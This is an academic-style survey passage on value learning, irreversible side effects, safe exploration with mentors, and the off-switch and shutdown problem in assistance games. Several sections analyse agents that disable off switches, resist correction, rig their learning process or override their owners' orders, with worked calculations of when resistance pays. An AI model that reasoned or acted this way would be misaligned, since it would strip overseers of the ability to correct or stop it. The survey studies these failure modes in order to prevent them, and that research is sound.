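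According to *Proper value learning through indifference*, an earlier formula for the correction failed when the new utility function differed from the old one only by a constant. If the new function was the old one minus 10, the agent would behave the same way under both, so it would receive no compensation, end up 10 units of utility worse off, and therefore resist the change. If the new function was the old one plus 10, the agent would give up as much as 10 units to make the change happen.

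Indifference also has drawbacks. Until the switch, the robot optimizes only for cleaning, so it would use up all the flour if that helped it clean slightly better, even a minute before its owner asked it to cook. Armstrong calls this sacrifice of future goals a necessary feature of the design, but accepts that it may be undesirable. The robot also has no reason to ask what its owner wants, and giving it one would make it no longer indifferent to the switch. Armstrong also reports the objections that the agent might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values, and that it might build other agents without such a mechanism.

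*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar agent that plans as if its current reward function will never change. In the rocks and diamonds world, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. But it wouldn't protect its reward function from accidental damage. It may also put rocks in the goal area and later have to remove them, because it never prepares for a change of goal.

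Designers would like to be able to correct a learning process after they switch the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, since the agent can influence those people. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers must rigorously work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* also describes a possible compromise, in which an agent has an uninfluenceable learning process and plans as if nobody will change that process. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to stop them. They still have to notice the fault before the agent does something they can't undo.

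## Irreversible actions taken before the evidence is in

An agent with a sound learning process can still do damage before it has learned much. Its first actions depend almost entirely on its utility prior, and by the time its posterior converges, it may have destroyed something to which the correct utility function assigns high utility. For example, a household robot clearing out an attic might burn a box of old letters and become certain a week later that its owner treasured them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its reward badly. The designers can correct the reward function at once, but doing so doesn't repair the equipment.

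### Acting now or waiting

Suppose burning the letters is worth 10 under U1, which treats them as clutter, and −100 under U2, which treats them as keepsakes. Leaving them alone is worth 0. The robot can also wait a day, which costs 1 and reveals which function is correct. If p is the probability of U2, the two options are worth

Burn now: 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

Wait: 10 × (1 − p) + 0 × p − 1 = 9 − 10p

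The robot therefore waits only if p is at least 1%, and above 90% it leaves the letters alone without trying to find out. A robot that ignored the prospect of learning would compare burning the letters with keeping them forever, and would burn them whenever p was below about 9%. Taking that prospect into account changes the decision from burning to waiting when p is between 1% and about 9%.

If U2 is missing from the pool, p is zero. Burning is then worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so the robot burns the letters immediately.

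### Option value in economics

Economists studied the same choice in land use in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered a planner who can develop land now or preserve it for the time being. The planner can still develop preserved land later but cannot undo development. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning more about the land's value will therefore be biased toward developing it now.

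Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, explain that this result doesn't depend on risk aversion. The result also covers uncertainty about how much future generations will value an ecosystem, which is close to a value learner's uncertainty about its goal. They define option value as the value of later information if the decision maker stays flexible, minus its value if the decision maker doesn't. If p is 5%, a robot that has waited expects 9.5 from acting on the answer and 4.5 from acting without it, so the answer is worth 5. After the robot burns the letters, the answer is worth nothing to it, so the option value is 5, which easily justifies waiting.

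The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* stresses that this kind of value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Estimates of its size vary. A study of Costa Rican forests found that this value justified more conservation, but that properly valuing the forests' worldwide benefits mattered considerably more. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation they wanted for deciding now instead of a year later, with better information, was more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

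The original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and simple linear benefits. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews a dispute about what happens when the decision maker also chooses how much to commit. For example, a firm might have to buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. The firm may buy more machines if it expects to learn the price before hiring, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and colleagues argue that real exceptions to the original result are rare, but the example suggests that an agent that expects to learn won't always commit less, because some large commitments give it more room to use what it learns.

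### How far a value learner's caution goes

A value learner has some caution built in. Its designers don't need to add a rule against burning letters, because the decision rule already includes the benefit of knowing more before acting. The caution also grows with the stakes. If burning the letters had a utility of −10,000 under U2, the robot would wait whenever p was at least 0.01%.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a more general version. Their agent starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, and at each step there is a fixed chance q that a person reveals the correct one. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

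R′(s) = (1 − q) × R̄(s) + q × E[V*_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − q)γ in place of γ. R̄(s) is the average reward in state s, and V*_R(s) is the most the agent could achieve from s if R turned out to be correct. The second term rewards the agent for staying able to serve whichever goal it later receives, much as a taxi driver without a passenger waits where many likely customers are close by. If the expected wait for the answer grows without limit, the second term loses its influence and the agent can do no better than maximize R̄.

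This caution has several limits, the first of which comes from discounting. Suppose that in the letters example the loss of 100 under U2 comes 500 steps after the fire, when the owner looks for the letters. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the robot counts it as a loss of only 0.66, so burning the letters beats waiting at every value of p.

The robot has less reason to wait when delay does more harm. If waiting lowers utility by 5 instead of 1, the robot waits only if p is at least 5%. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD's example of climate policy, postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, a medical robot that waits for its patient to wake up and state her preferences may wait too long.

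An overconfident prior can be almost as bad as leaving the true utility function out of the candidates. An agent that is nearly certain of the wrong utility function expects to gain little from waiting for more evidence, so almost any drawback to waiting outweighs the expected benefit, as in the puppet example.

Finally, the agent has to recognize that an action is irreversible. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that it could restore the letters perfectly from a scan at no cost. It then values burning them at −1 under U2, so it prefers burning to waiting unless it is certain of U2. In many real cases, reversibility is a matter of degree. A replanted forest may look like the one it replaced but have a different ecology, so an agent with a crude model of forests could think it had undone the damage.

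### Traps in reinforcement learning

Agents that know their goal but not their environment face a similar problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if an agent that reaches it must fall behind the best policy by an amount that grows in proportion to time. In Kosoy's example, action a earns 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In a second possible environment, the two actions swap roles. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before trying an action, and the wrong action traps it permanently, so no algorithm can do well in both environments.

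Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from every mistake or are regularly reset. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a similar result for agents that are certain to approach optimal behavior eventually in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any untried plan leads to much higher rewards in some environment. If the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, every event either happens or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so limited that it can no longer destroy itself.

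The usual definition of eventual optimality leaves out the harm done by earlier irreversible actions. It compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's present position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there. By the same standard, a robot that burned its owner's letters would count as optimal if it served her perfectly afterwards.

A Bayesian agent that only maximizes expected reward doesn't have to explore everything. It can refuse a risky experiment if its prior makes a bad outcome likely enough. But then both its safety and its willingness to learn depend on the prior. With Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, an agent is too cautious and avoids a harmless action forever because it wrongly expects disaster.

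### Learning from someone who avoids traps

A person who already knows how to avoid traps can supply the missing information. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines this idea with planning for the worst plausible case. The agent selects its models of the world in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

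If the robot applies this rule to the letters with β = 0.999, it takes U2 into account once p reaches 0.1%. The worst case is then −100 for burning the letters, −1 for waiting and 0 for doing nothing, so the robot does nothing. This extreme caution keeps the letters safe, but it also stops the robot from learning what its owner wants, because waiting to find out could lose 1 unit of utility.

Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor who can act in the agent's place. At each step, the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's expected reward under those models exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. It can also do better than the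 mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent learns to choose the larger one more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened before, provided that recognizing E doesn't take too much computation:

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the second model's prior probability divided by the true model's. No observation can separate the two models before E happens, so the second model's posterior probability relative to the true model doesn't change. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the second model into account and avoids E. A false threat like this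 paralyzed the agent with the dogmatic prior, but here it is useful because the designers don't have to describe the catastrophe or even think of it.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, β must be at least 0.9999995 to keep the risk below 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the true model is in the pool and that the agent's actual rewards never fall to zero. It applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent is just as reluctant to produce the first cure for a disease as it is to cause the first explosion. Nobody can compute the agent's policy except for very simple pools, and the performance guarantees set no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

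Kosoy gives explicit rates for a more restricted problem. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how an adviser behaves in it. It repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser has some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If not, it lets the adviser choose. In the example with a and b, the agent can identify its environment once it sees the adviser choose a.

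This method requires an adviser who never enters a trap and who takes a best long-term action with at least some small probability. Even if the adviser is otherwise mediocre, the agent approaches the best possible performance. If the planning horizon grows by a factor of 10,000, Kosoy's bound on the average loss per step shrinks by a factor of 10, while the bound on the number of requests for help grows by a factor of 10. The states, actions and hypotheses must be finite in number, and designers have to tune the algorithm to a particular discount factor. All the hypotheses share one known reward function, so the adviser protects the agent from mistakes about where its actions lead, but not from a wrong goal.

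*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a newer result that requires neither a finite list of situations nor a prior. Before taking an action, the agent looks for a similar past situation in which its mentor, when asked, took that action. If none is similar enough, the agent asks the mentor for help. The proof assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually apply to a 3.1 mm spot.

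Under this assumption and some standard ones, the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both fall toward zero, even though some errors are permanent and the agent may never see the same situation twice. In the part of the proof about avoiding catastrophe, the agent never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's actions, so the correct utility function doesn't need to be in any set of candidates. However, the agent only matches the mentor, whose performance may be far from the best possible.

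The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps with a request shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, the bound falls to 1% after 10^8 steps if n is 1 and after 10^44 if n is 10. A household robot would therefore need a very compact description of what makes two situations similar.

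### Caution without a mentor

Other methods try to make the agent cautious without anyone to ask. The robots in "Inverse Reward Design" avoided lava by choosing routes with the best worst case across a sample of candidate reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two versions of this rule:

Whole route: maximize min_i Σ_t R_i(s_t)

Step by step: maximize Σ_t min_i R_i(s_t)

Suppose a route crosses a swamp and then gravel. One candidate values the swamp at −3 and the gravel at 2, and the other reverses these values. The whole route is worth −1 under both candidates, but the second rule takes the worst value at each step and gets −6, so it would prefer a detour worth −2 under both. The second rule is more conservative, but it worked better in the researchers' tests. They suggest this is because, for each type of terrain, it needs only one sampled candidate that captures the danger,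 while the first rule needs a single candidate that captures all the dangers.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled candidates. None of these methods has a guarantee like those for agents with mentors. A sample can miss an improbable candidate. With 50 independent draws, a candidate with a probability of 0.1% has only about a 5% chance of appearing. If the designers set the zero point at the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay put when the candidates disagree, which is safe if there is lava ahead but unsafe if the robot is on a railway line.

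Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced, doesn't require a posterior. The designers supply a main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions R_i, and the agent loses reward for changing how well it could pursue the auxiliary ones:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve under R_i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose a robot could achieve 10, 8 and 6 under three auxiliary functions if it did nothing, but only 10, 2 and 0 after burning the letters. The changes add up to 12, which is half the do-nothing total of 24. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.5, which reduces a reward of 1 for burning the letters to about 0.67. The robot would do better to move the box to the garage if that earned 0.9 and didn't change what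 it could achieve under the auxiliary functions.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, the agent could hide without penalty from people who wanted to switch it off, since staying on would help it with nearly every goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on this method, similarly argues that penalizing any change helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

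In small gridworlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that a single random function was enough to avoid many side effects in larger environments. This is encouraging because designers don't have to know what they forgot to specify. Random functions probably work because a few kinds of damage, such as breaking things or blocking paths, interfere with many different goals.

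Random goals may not protect something that matters only to people. For example, burning the letters hardly affects a robot's ability to reach the kitchen or stack boxes. The setting of λ also matters. Side effects returned when it was small, and when it was above 1, the agent never reached its target in environments where reaching it ended the episode.

Delayed effects cause another problem. In one test, an off switch shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. At the first step, the agent could still disable the switch one step later, so disabling it immediately seems to change very little. With a discount factor of 0.996 and a single auxiliary function that rewards staying on, the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1, even though being on is worth 250 more than being off. An agent that learned the task by trial and error disabled the switch. Designers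 can reduce the problem by having the agent predict further ahead, but the agent then needs a good model of its environment.

These methods give different results when the correct utility function is missing from the pool.

| Method | What stops the robot from burning the letters | If U2 is missing from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing expected utility, with a chance to learn | U2 has a probability of at least 1% | It burns them |
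| Pessimism with a mentor | A sufficiently probable model predicts disaster | It holds back only if another such model predicts disaster |
| Delegation to an adviser | Some remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never burn them | It burns them if no remaining hypothesis implies this |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations | The mentor has never burned anything similar | It still asks |
| Worst case over sampled candidates | U2 appears in the sample | It burns them |
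| Attainable utility preservation | Burning them would greatly change its ability to pursue other goals | It holds back if the auxiliary goals depend on the letters |

All the methods with proven safety guarantees rely on a person who already avoids irreversible mistakes. Cohen and Hutter have this person, the mentor, choose actions rather than watch for danger, because people may fail to recognize a complicated plan that ends in disaster even if they would never carry it out themselves. This works while the agent's options resemble the mentor's. A much more capable agent will have options that no person has had, and it can learn little about them from the mentor's example except to avoid them.

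## Agents that learn from a person who knows the goal

A mentor who knows the correct utility function can help an agent learn it, as well as keep the agent away from traps. Everything she does is evidence about the function, and she can choose her actions partly to teach the agent. An assistance game models this relationship with two players, the person and the agent, who share a goal that only the person knows.

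### How the game fills in the design

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the game its standard definition. The game begins with a starting state and a goal, θ, drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step both players see the state of the world, choose actions and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward is the person's, so a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

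The game supplies every part of a value learner. The possible goals are the pool of candidate utility functions, and the distribution they are drawn from is the prior. The person's policy is the likelihood, because it gives the probability of each of her actions under each goal. The machine updates its posterior by Bayes' rule whenever she acts.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person and the machine can do just as well if the machine bases its actions only on the current state and its posterior over utility functions. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had an assistant infer a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment, so she had no reason to teach the assistant.

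### Why the likelihood depends on her whole strategy

Suppose a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects her to maximize her immediate reward will infer that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 immediately but increases the value of what the robot makes by 4.1.

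In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. She now makes two staples only when θ is below 0.45, so the robot's average estimate after seeing two staples is 0.22 instead of 0.25. The same action leads to a different estimate because she would have acted differently at other values of θ, so the robot has to know what she would have done under every goal to interpret any one action.

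Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and instructive demonstrations in a simulated grid world, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions for each condition. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about other areas. An instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas, and the robot did better on all three measures.

The simulated teacher knew how the robot would learn, but a real user and robot have to arrive at compatible strategies without planning them together. If the robot is wrong about the user's strategy, its likelihood is misspecified. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) draws on cognitive models of people to describe realistically how they would act.

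### The off-switch calculation

An assistance game can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an act whose utility U to its owner is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the act and let her decide whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. If π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, the options are worth

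Act: E[U]

Switch off: 0

Defer: E[π(U) × U]

Suppose the act is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking the owner has an expected value of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. An owner who never makes mistakes allows the act only if it is good, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The robot defers for the same reason any agent wants free information before making a decision.

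| Probability that the act is good | Act | Defer to a faultless owner | Defer to an owner who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.49 |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

At 0.99 confidence, the robot defers to an owner who never errs, but gains only 0.03 by doing so. If she errs 5% of the time, she will block a good act more often than she stops a bad one, so the robot prefers to act without her permission. The error rate it tolerates falls as its confidence rises, from just under 27% at 0.8 to just under 1.5% at 0.99.

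Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by letting a faultless owner decide whether to switch it off, and strictly gains if it is unsure whether its planned action is good or bad. This holds only if her decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would never do better by waiting for her than by taking the better of its other two options, acting immediately or switching itself off.

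For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive the gain from deferring:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

π′(U) measures how steeply her chance of approving the act rises with its utility. The robot therefore defers more readily when it is uncertain and when her decisions track what is good for her. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool fails on both counts, since it knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

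In simulations, the robot achieved the most when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose among.

### When obedience should give way

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that gets an order from a person at every step and can ignore it. They prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person never makes mistakes. If the person does make mistakes, the robot can learn from the orders what the person wants and sometimes achieve a better result than it would by obeying.

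For example, suppose a robot has learned that its owner prefers tea to coffee by a utility of 1. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she orders coffee by mistake on 27% of mornings. A robot that always brings tea obeys only 73% of her orders, but gains an average of 0.27 utility per morning over a robot that always obeys. If she actually wants coffee when she orders it, though, the robot that always brings tea gets 27% of her orders wrong.

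Milli and colleagues simulated robots that modeled a person's preferences using the wrong set of features. A robot with missing features obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but eventually learned to do as well as possible. When designers are unsure which features matter, it is therefore better to include extra ones than to risk leaving some out.

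They also tested a way for the robot to notice missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates her preferences from that order alone and checks whether that estimate would have led it to obey. If it often would not have, the robot keeps obeying. When features were missing, this robot did better than one without the check, and with a complete list of features it eventually did just as well.

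The check uses a maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior and picks the candidate that makes the person's orders most probable. A robot that acts on this estimate also makes the same choices whatever error rate it assumes for the person, provided her mistakes are Boltzmann-distributed. The full Bayesian robot has neither advantage, although it is the best possible robot when its model is correct.

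### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting its owner decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky objects that a capable agent would usually have such a source. His objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

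If a robot is 80% sure that its act has utility U = +2 rather than −3, and its owner errs 5% of the time, deferring to her has an expected utility of 1.49. If the robot instead disables its off switch and studies her until it knows U, its expected utility is 1.6, minus any loss from disabling the switch and studying her. It therefore prefers to disable the switch if that loss is less than 0.11.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine that assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine rules out blue paperclips, which leaves two candidates.

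Suppose the machine could achieve 1 under the correct candidate if it knew which one was correct, and people left to themselves would achieve 0.6. Guessing is worth 0.5 to the machine, so letting people switch it off is better than guessing. Resisting, finding out which candidate is correct and then acting on it is better still, at almost 1. The machine therefore resists, asks people for their favorite color and, when they answer red, fills the universe with red paperclips.

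If one of the three candidate utility functions were correct, this resistance would serve people by their own standards. But the programmer tried to switch the machine off because all three were wrong. The machine assigns that possibility a probability of zero, so it can treat the attempt only as evidence about which of the three is correct.

Yudkowsky adds that the agent can have a reason to protect itself from shutdown even if it never becomes certain of a wrong goal. Once it expects no further evidence worth collecting, it will stop investigating and act on the average of the remaining candidate utility functions. If it can foresee that point, it has this reason even before it stops investigating.

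### A sign error

A programming mistake can have the same effect as a bad pool. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot choosing between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. The unknown θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, in which case the robot thinks the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ.

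A robot with this error thinks the risky plan is worth at least 2 whatever θ is. It can learn only about θ from the person's orders, so they never make it choose the safe plan. In the 5% of games where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the person loses 50. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch that the person can use partway through the risky plan. Switching off is worth 0, but a faulty robot expects carrying on to be worth at least 2, so it ignores the instruction to switch off. Several repairs also fail to fix this.

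| Design | What a robot with the sign error does | Best average result |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to obey | Carries on | Negative |
| Always obeys the switch | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| Always obeys the switch, but can take a route that avoids it | Takes that route | Negative |
| Gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a robot with the correct formula | 0 |
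| Gets as much for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on | Avoids the switch if doing so brings even a trivial gain | Negative if there is a gain, positive if there is a small loss |

An off switch is most useful when something goes wrong that the designers didn't foresee, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the design being correct. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, attached to an agent that has no incentive to remove it even if its prior and reward function are wrong. He leaves open how to build such an agent.

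He also shows how the check for missing features can fail. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot correctly predicts that the person will always choose that action, passes the check, and then carries out the bad version forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never obey a shutdown order again.

### Russell's reply and what it needs

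Astral Codex Ten also published a reply by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the papers that introduced these games. Russell objects that an agent can become certain of a very bad utility function only if its designers gave all the better ones a probability of zero. An agent with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

He also applies the off-switch argument to the agent's plan to keep learning. Even staying on to observe people might use scarce resources or block a railway line, so an agent that isn't sure people would accept this should announce the plan and let them decide. The pool of candidates doesn't have to contain the exact utility function. If pursuing a slightly different one gave people 99.9% of the possible utility, they would probably still be far better off than they could make themselves.

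This reply succeeds only if the usual conditions on the pool, prior, likelihood and evidence hold for at least one good enough utility function. The person's mistakes must also be rare enough that deferring to them is worthwhile while the agent is still learning.

Russell's 99.9% has to hold for the results of pursuing the function, which is much harder to guarantee than agreement in ordinary cases. The smiling-puppet proxy, for example, agrees in ordinary cases but falls short of 99.9% when an agent pursues it.

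Yudkowsky answers that a rule meeting these conditions would produce an agent people could trust without an off switch. If the rule learns the wrong goal, uncertainty during learning won't make the agent accept correction afterward. He seems right about an agent that has finished learning. But Russell's argument has force while the agent is still unsure, when even a fairly unreliable person can tell it something useful. The protection that uncertainty provides fades as the posterior narrows, even if it narrows to the wrong goal.

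*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent in an assistance game obeys shutdown requests. Two of them are that the person never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better, and that the agent knows what the person has observed. The agent may therefore disobey if the person makes mistakes or has private information.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic about agents that care about human preferences. It points out that an explicit request to shut down changes what the agent should expect to happen if it carries on. Because a catastrophe would be so bad, many such agents would want to shut down when asked. An agent that refused would have to be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned about them. The argument is persuasive for agents with a reasonable model of people, but Yudkowsky and Carey are worried about agents that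 are confused about human preferences.

### Incomplete preferences and absolute priorities

In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argued in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that uncertainty about a single utility function isn't enough. They rebuilt the off-switch game so that the agent learns from a person's recorded choices before deciding whether to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had already recast it as a game of incomplete information, but Benavoli and colleagues criticized that version for treating an irrational person as someone who minimizes her own utility. In their version, the person makes mistakes mainly when two options are nearly equal.

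An agent with no uncertainty never prefers to defer to someone who makes mistakes. If communication also reduces utility, such an agent won't defer even to someone who makes no mistakes.

The next argument concerns people who can't compare two options. Suppose a woman judges apartments by light and quiet. One apartment scores 3 for light and 0 for quiet, and the other scores 0 for light and 2 for quiet. If she has to choose, she gives light a weight of w and quiet a weight of 1 − w, and picks the bright apartment if w is above 0.4. If w varies between 0.35 and 0.45 from day to day, she will keep reversing her choice.

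An agent that assumes she has one utility function will take these reversals for mistakes, which weaken its reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable. The agent then learns several utility functions and uses a rule such as preferring one option to another only if it is better according to all of them. If the person makes no mistakes, no alternative is then clearly better than deferring to her. However, the agent needs more evidence to learn several functions than to learn one.

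They also argue that a shutdown command needs absolute priority. An ordinary utility function is Archimedean, so enough small gains can outweigh any large one. Suppose obeying is worth 10 and each task the agent could finish by disobeying is worth 4. The agent obeys if it has two tasks left and disobeys if it has three. Making obedience infinitely valuable doesn't help, because adding a task's value to infinity still gives infinity, so the agent can't rank good work above bad.

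The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the agent first compares options by whether they comply with a person's command and considers its tasks only to break ties. Its first priority is to be off if she says "shut down" and on if she says "stay on", so it gains nothing by pressing its own switch against her wishes.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest building this priority in, because an agent could easily fail to learn it from examples of people's choices. The agent's obedience would then not depend on its posterior over her other goals, which partly addresses Carey's concern. But the agent chooses only after she has given the command, so the model doesn't cover an agent that talks her out of giving it. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the effects of time, including an agent's incentive to prepare now to manipulate the switch later.

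Absolute priorities can also make an agent useless when outcomes are uncertain. A strict rule against killing could forbid driving, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown command avoids much of this problem because its meaning is clear. But if every action slightly changes the chance that a future shutdown will succeed, an agent that puts this chance first will hardly ever consider its tasks.

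### How far such agents can be computed

When two players share a goal but have different private information, finding their best strategies is NEXP-complete in general, and standard methods take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to convert an assistance game into a planning problem for a single decision maker who can't see the full state. The number of hidden states in that problem is the number of world states times the number of goals, so 50 world states and 100 goals give 5,000 hidden states.

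The converted problem is still hard because, at each step, the planner has to choose an action for the person under every possible goal. With 10 goals and 5 actions, there are 5^10, or almost 10 million, combinations for a single step.

Even with the person's strategy fixed, an agent can't update a very large pool one candidate at a time. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, puts an explicit prior on reward functions and can estimate the posterior by sampling. The program starts with one reward function R, proposes a slightly different one R′, and compares them:

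P(R′ | h) / P(R | h) = [P(h | R′) × P(R′)] / [P(h | R) × P(R)]

If the ratio is above 1, the program moves to R′. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio. This version assumes that a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed. Over a long run, the program visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probabilities. It doesn't need to add up the probabilities of the whole pool, because that sum cancels in the ratio. But to calculate P(h | R′), the program must work out how someone with that reward function would behave, which can mean solving a new planning problem for every proposal. Milli and colleagues note that the method can require a great deal of computation in complex environments.

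Approximations that need less computation may be good enough for deciding when to defer. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An agent that kept only its best estimate never deferred. The three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty led to fairly similar decisions, although only the one that needed the most computation sampled from the posterior without simplifying it to a bell curve.

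*AssistanceZero* (2025) applies methods from game-playing programs to a Minecraft-like world with about 10^400 possible goals. An agent couldn't list them all, but it may be able to represent its beliefs about them compactly. For example, a building with 400 positions and ten possible blocks in each has 10^400 designs. If the agent treated the positions as independent, it could describe its beliefs with 4,000 probabilities.

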